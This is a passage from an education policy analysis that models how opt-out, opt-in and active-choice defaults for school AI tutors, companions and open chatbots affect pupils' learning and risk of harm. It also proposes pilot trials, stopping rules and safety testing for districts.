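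Opt-out has about twice the effect of opt-in, but both effects are tiny. The opt-out gain of 0.0095 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th. All of the gain goes to regular users, who number 475 under opt-out and 220 under opt-in.

The next table changes the assumptions one row at a time.

| What changes | Opt-out | Opt-in by text |
|---|---|---|
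| Nothing | 0.0095 | 0.0044 |
| Only 78% stay enrolled under opt-out | 0.0078 | 0.0044 |
| Regular users gain 0.08 | 0.0038 | 0.0018 |
| 30% of parents opt in | 0.0095 | 0.0120 |
| Only 2% of enrolled pupils use the tutor regularly under opt-out | 0.0038 | 0.0044 |
| Teachers put the tutor in the timetable (61% use it regularly and gain 0.14) | 0.081 | 0.0094 |

Opt-in has more regular users than opt-out in two rows, but both rows are less plausible than they look. In one, 30% of parents opt in and a fifth of their children use the tutor regularly, which gives 600 regular users. Nearly all of those families would also keep the tutor under opt-out, yet that row lists only 475 regular users for opt-out. Both numbers can be right only if opting in itself makes families use the tutor more, for example because a parent who has signed up might remind the child to practise. No known study has measured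 this effect for chatbots. Without it, opt-out should produce at least as many regular users as opt-in.

Whether sessions are timetabled matters more than the default. The last row uses the estimates from Tennessee's second year. Timetabled sessions for only the 11% of pupils who opt in would raise the district's average about as much as giving 95% of pupils a tutor and leaving them to open it themselves. But the gain in Tennessee came mostly from practice, and its schools already had staff for the sessions.

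### Active choice with each fallback

Active choice enrols more pupils than opt-in, but the extra pupils are probably less keen. The table therefore assumes that a fifth of the 1,100 pupils whose parents would opt in by text become regular users, compared with about 3% of everyone else. These rates reproduce the 475 regular users under opt-out. For active choice, the table assumes that 60% of parents reply and 70% of those say yes, as in the earlier example of a school form. It also assumes that those who say yes include the parents of all 1,100 pupils.

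| Rule | Pupils enrolled | Regular users | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by website | 80 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| Opt-in by text | 1,100 | 220 | 0.0044 |
| Active choice, silence means no | 4,200 | 314 | 0.0063 |
| Active choice, silence means yes | 8,200 | 436 | 0.0087 |
| Opt-out | 9,500 | 475 | 0.0095 |

Active choice with an "off" fallback enrols almost four times as many pupils as opt-in by text, but produces only 94 more regular users. Compared with opt-out, it loses about a third of the learning gain but ensures that every enrolled family has explicitly agreed. That may be worthwhile when the gain is this small. If the tutor is used in timetabled lessons, however, this option leaves more than half the class without it, so the loss is much larger.

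With 95% of forms returned, the district would have about 390 regular users if missing forms counted as a no and about 400 if they counted as a yes. Chasing forms could therefore make the choice of fallback matter much less.

### How much harm would cancel the gain

The learning formula leaves out harm. Under the starting assumptions, opt-out produces 255 more regular users than opt-in by text. If each gains *b* and suffers an expected harm *h*, measured in the same units, the net benefit of opt-out is

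255 × (*b* − *h*).

The break-even harm is therefore *b*, or 0.20 standard deviations per extra regular user. If these less keen pupils gain only 0.05, the break-even harm falls to 0.05.

The district could weigh learning gains against serious harms by deciding how many regular users' gains it would give up to prevent one serious incident, such as a suicide attempt, that the chatbot would otherwise cause. This is a more natural comparison than measuring the harm in standard deviations of maths scores. If the district would give up the gains of *W* regular users, the break-even risk of such an incident is one in *W* for each extra regular user.

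| Gains the district would give up to prevent one serious incident | Break-even risk per extra regular user | Frequency of extra incidents at that risk, with 255 extra users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pupils' | 1 in 1,000 a year | One every 4 years |
| 10,000 pupils' | 1 in 10,000 a year | One every 39 years |
| 100,000 pupils' | 1 in 100,000 a year | One every 392 years |

A district makes this exchange whenever it turns on a tutor that carries some risk or withholds one that would help. Many people will object to any such exchange, but stating *W* lets others challenge the one the district has made.

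Pupils who hardly use the tutor can also come to harm, for example if they first open it during a crisis at night. Opt-out enrols 8,400 more pupils than opt-in by text, about 33 times the number of regular users it adds. If every enrolled pupil faces the same risk, the one-in-10,000 limit falls to about one in 330,000.

No district could tell from its own records whether the risk was that low. The case for an opt-out tutor therefore depends on its topic limits and distress alerts, which staff can test before any pupil has access.

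### The same calculation for a companion

Nobody has shown that companions benefit children on average, so there is little gain to weigh against the harm. *Agency in the Algorithm*, a report from the American education nonprofit Bellwether, puts the share of teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support or advice at 10% to 18%. Suppose 15% of pupils enrolled under opt-out use a companion regularly. Suppose the share is 60% among pupils whose parents opt in, since families are unlikely to sign up unless the child wants a companion. There would then be 1,425 regular users under opt-out and 660 under opt-in.

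The trial that compared a companion with word games found no overall effect on loneliness. If the benefit, *b*, is zero, the break-even harm is also zero, and any expected harm favours the "off" default. Suppose instead that companions reduced loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, and that the district valued this as much as an equal gain in learning. If the district would give up gains of 0.20 for 10,000 tutor users to prevent one serious incident, it should give up the smaller gains for 40,000 companion users to do the same. The break-even risk for companions would then be a quarter of the tutor's, but companions did much worse than general-purpose assistants in tests with simulated emergencies.

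Teenagers can also use companions on their own phones. Suppose half of the 765 extra users would do so if the school's companion were off. If the two products are equally good or bad, this halves the effect of the default but does not change which default is better. That could change if the alternative is more dangerous. If neither product had any benefit, turning on the school's companion would reduce total harm only if the alternative did more than twice as much harm per user. A vendor that makes this argument should have to prove that the alternative is that harmful, because the other half of the extra users would otherwise have no companion at all.

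### The same calculation for an open chatbot

With an open chatbot, the result depends on how many pupils let it do their work. Let *s* be the share of regular users who mostly copy answers and lose *l*, while the others ask for explanations and gain *g*. The average effect on a regular user is

(1 − *s*)*g* − *sl*,

which is zero when *s* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the gain and the loss are both 0.20, the chatbot lowers average learning once more than half of regular users copy.

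*Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a national survey by Common Sense Media, found that 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those used it in ways that handed over their thinking. With *s* at 65%, the average effect on a regular user is −0.06. This may be too pessimistic, because a teenager who sometimes copies may also ask for explanations. If copying does only half as much harm as explanations do good, the break-even share rises to two-thirds and the average effect is close to zero.

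Pupils need less encouragement to use an open chatbot than a tutor, so this example assumes that regular users make up 40% of those enrolled under opt-out and 60% of those enrolled under opt-in. If the average effect is −0.06 standard deviations, opt-out lowers learning by 0.023 standard deviations and opt-in by only 0.004, because opt-out now enrols more pupils in something that harms learning.

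The school's decision can change less than these figures suggest, because most teenagers already have a chatbot at home. If 70% of the extra users would have used another chatbot anyway, the difference between the defaults shrinks from 0.019 to about 0.006. An "off" default on school accounts is still sensible, but it is unlikely to end copying. Having pupils write in class would reduce copying more, since they cannot then use a phone to do the work.

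| Product | Effect on a regular user | Opt-out | Opt-in by text | What could reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that pupils open themselves | +0.20 in learning | +0.0095 | +0.0044 | Serious harm, or much more use among families who actively say yes |
| Timetabled tutor | +0.14 in learning | +0.081 | +0.0094 | Serious harm, or lessons that taught more without it |
| Open chatbot | −0.06 in learning | −0.023 | −0.004 | Fewer than half of regular users copying |
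| Companion | 0 in loneliness | 0, before harm | 0, before harm | Proven benefits, or a much more dangerous alternative |

The better default usually depends on whether the product helps or harms pupils, while enrolment affects the size of the benefit or harm. A district with a limited budget for evidence should therefore find out whether pupils copy answers and how the product responds to distress before paying for a more exact forecast of enrolment.

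### A split policy

A district can set different defaults for different uses. Under a split policy, a tutor restricted to school subjects is on during lessons unless a parent refuses, open conversation is off, and protections are on for everyone. The table compares this policy with simpler ones, using the same assumptions and one more, that 15% of pupils enrolled in an open chatbot use it for emotional support.

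| Policy | Average learning effect | Pupils using a school account for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Open chatbot, opt-in by text | −0.004 | 165 |
| Open chatbot, opt-out | −0.023 | 1,425 |
| Split policy, tutor in the timetable | +0.081 | Close to 0 if the restriction works |
| Split policy, tutor left for pupils to open | +0.0095 | Close to 0 if the restriction works |

Most of the split policy's advantage comes from its timetabled sessions. If a district can't staff them, the policy helps so little that pupils would lose little under a ban, which is simpler to run. A long ban would need more justification than a short one, because products and evidence change. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI.

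Protections should be on by default, so that they don't depend on parents finding a setting. They should include limits on topics, alerts to a named adult and a ban on romantic role-play. This part of the policy has the clearest support from parents. In the National Parents Union poll, 90% wanted the law to require an alert to parents when a child discusses harmful or illegal behaviour with a chatbot, and 89% wanted warnings before sensitive content. The district should tell pupils about the alerts and let the school counsellor handle cases where contacting a parent could endanger the child.

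ITIF proposes letting parents set a "child flag" on children's own devices that identifies the user as under age to every app. But children whose parents never set the flag would remain unprotected. The district can avoid this problem on school accounts by turning on protections itself.

New York City has a split policy. It bans pupil-facing AI through eighth grade for one year, except for assistive technology, but allows limited use in high schools. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 high-school pupils can take part in five pilots, in no more than five classes per school, with a trained teacher supervising. The tools have narrow purposes. For example, Quill helps pupils find evidence in a text, and Edia coaches them through maths problems.

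New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says pupils are expected to use Quill for 15 minutes a week and Edia for 20, and that Edia is for practice in class, "never homework". In Tennessee, pupils averaged 30 minutes a week. If the effect is proportional to time, Edia would produce a gain of about 0.06. To have a good chance of detecting that gain, the city would need about 5,000 pupils with the tool and 5,000 without it, and more to allow for differences between schools.

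The policy restricts AI well, but the city may not learn much about AI from it. Any high school can apply for a pilot, and officials consider each application separately. Schools that apply may have keener teachers, so comparing them with other schools would mix the effect of the tool with that of the staff. New York City Public Schools is still developing a "limited evaluation plan", and its advisory coalition is due to make recommendations in April 2027. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among the suitable ones by lottery at almost no cost.

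It is also unclear whether parents have a choice. The city promises to send guidance to families in the pilot classes, but campaigners complain that the pilots have no "opt-in/opt-out structure", K-12 Dive reports. Close supervision reduces the risk to pupils but does not address the objections of parents who oppose the technology itself.

### Randomising the default across schools

A district that could accept either default can assign them to schools by lottery. The restricted tutor is suitable for such a trial, but a companion is not, because the district would have to turn on a product it has good reason to keep off.

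The most useful comparison is between opt-out and active choice with an "off" fallback. Opt-in through a website would enrol so few pupils that the district would learn little from it. If the district has 20 schools with 500 pupils each, it can sort them into ten pairs with similar grades and family incomes, then toss a coin to decide which school in each pair uses opt-out. Both groups should get the same tutor, teacher training and lesson time, so that only the rule for parents differs.

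Randomising whole schools avoids some confusion for parents. Bergman and colleagues randomised individual pupils in Washington and estimate that 536 households had children in different groups, so one parent could receive opposite instructions about the same service. With a chatbot, pupils could also share access with classmates.

The disadvantage is that 20 schools are too few to measure a modest effect on learning. For *k* schools under each default and *m* pupils per school, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

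2.8 × √(2(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*)/*k*),

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in test scores that lies between schools. If *ρ* is 0.05 after adjusting for earlier scores, the answer is about 0.3 standard deviations. The expected difference between opt-out and opt-in by text, even with the tutor in the timetable, is about 0.07, and detecting that would take roughly 160 schools under each default. Active choice would enrol more pupils than opt-in, so its difference from opt-out would be smaller still.

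Bergman and colleagues planned for the same problem. They expected fewer than 15% of parents to opt in and calculated that even with 20% enrolment, they would need nearly 80,000 pupils to detect a gain of 0.1 grade points. So they kept both opt-in groups small and used them mainly to measure enrolment.

A single district should use separate comparisons to study uptake and learning. Comparing schools can show how many parents agree, refuse or don't respond, and how many pupils become regular users. To study learning, the district can randomly choose which classes within each school start in autumn and which in spring, then test all of them in January without AI. This keeps differences between schools from affecting the comparison, although the district may still need to combine its results with those of neighbouring districts.

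### Outcomes and stopping rules

The district should publish what it will measure, and what it will do about each result, before the first pupil logs in. Otherwise, staff who like the tutor can judge it by whichever measure improved. The main outcome could be the share of all eligible pupils who use the tutor for at least 20 minutes a week. Further outcomes could be enrolment, scores on tests taken without AI, and safety incidents. The analysis should include pupils whose parents refused, because leaving them out would make the defaults look more alike than they are.

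The district could adopt opt-out only if it raises regular use by at least ten percentage points compared with active choice. If the gain is smaller, the district would use active choice, because it gets a clear answer from more parents with little loss of learning. The ten-point threshold is a judgement about how much regular use the district would give up to get an explicit yes from parents, and the school board should set it in public before seeing the data.

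The district can also set stopping rules such as these:

1. Each month a counsellor uses a test account to drop hints of distress during schoolwork. If no alert reaches the named adult, the tutor goes off in every school until the vendor fixes it.
2. If staff confirm that the tutor has encouraged self-harm or engaged in sexual talk with a pupil, it goes off everywhere the same day.
3. If classes that started in autumn do worse in January than those still waiting, by a margin set in advance, the spring classes do not start.

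One named employee should have the power to apply these rules without asking the vendor or calling a meeting. The district should not expand the pilot before it ends, even if early results are good, because use may fall once the novelty wears off.

Pupils should also take part in the pilot. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants governments to consult children on digital policy and to assess how decisions will affect children's rights. A district can ask pupils beforehand what would make them avoid or misuse the tutor, and run an anonymous survey halfway through. Pupils will often know before adults do that the topic restriction is easy to get round.

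### After a product change

A result applies to the version of the AI pupils used. In the middle of Tennessee's second year, Khan Academy changed how its tutor opened, and the researchers could study the change because they knew its date. A district should keep a dated record of every change to the model, the instructions it runs on, and its features. The contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes and, where possible, delay them until a school holiday.

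Staff should repeat the homework and distress tests on each new version before pupils get it. If the version passes and adds no new functions, the district can keep the existing default, but it should analyse results from before and after the change separately. Major new features should stay off until the district has reviewed them and parents have responded. If a tutor can no longer keep to school subjects, the district should end its opt-out default, because it approved that default for a different product.
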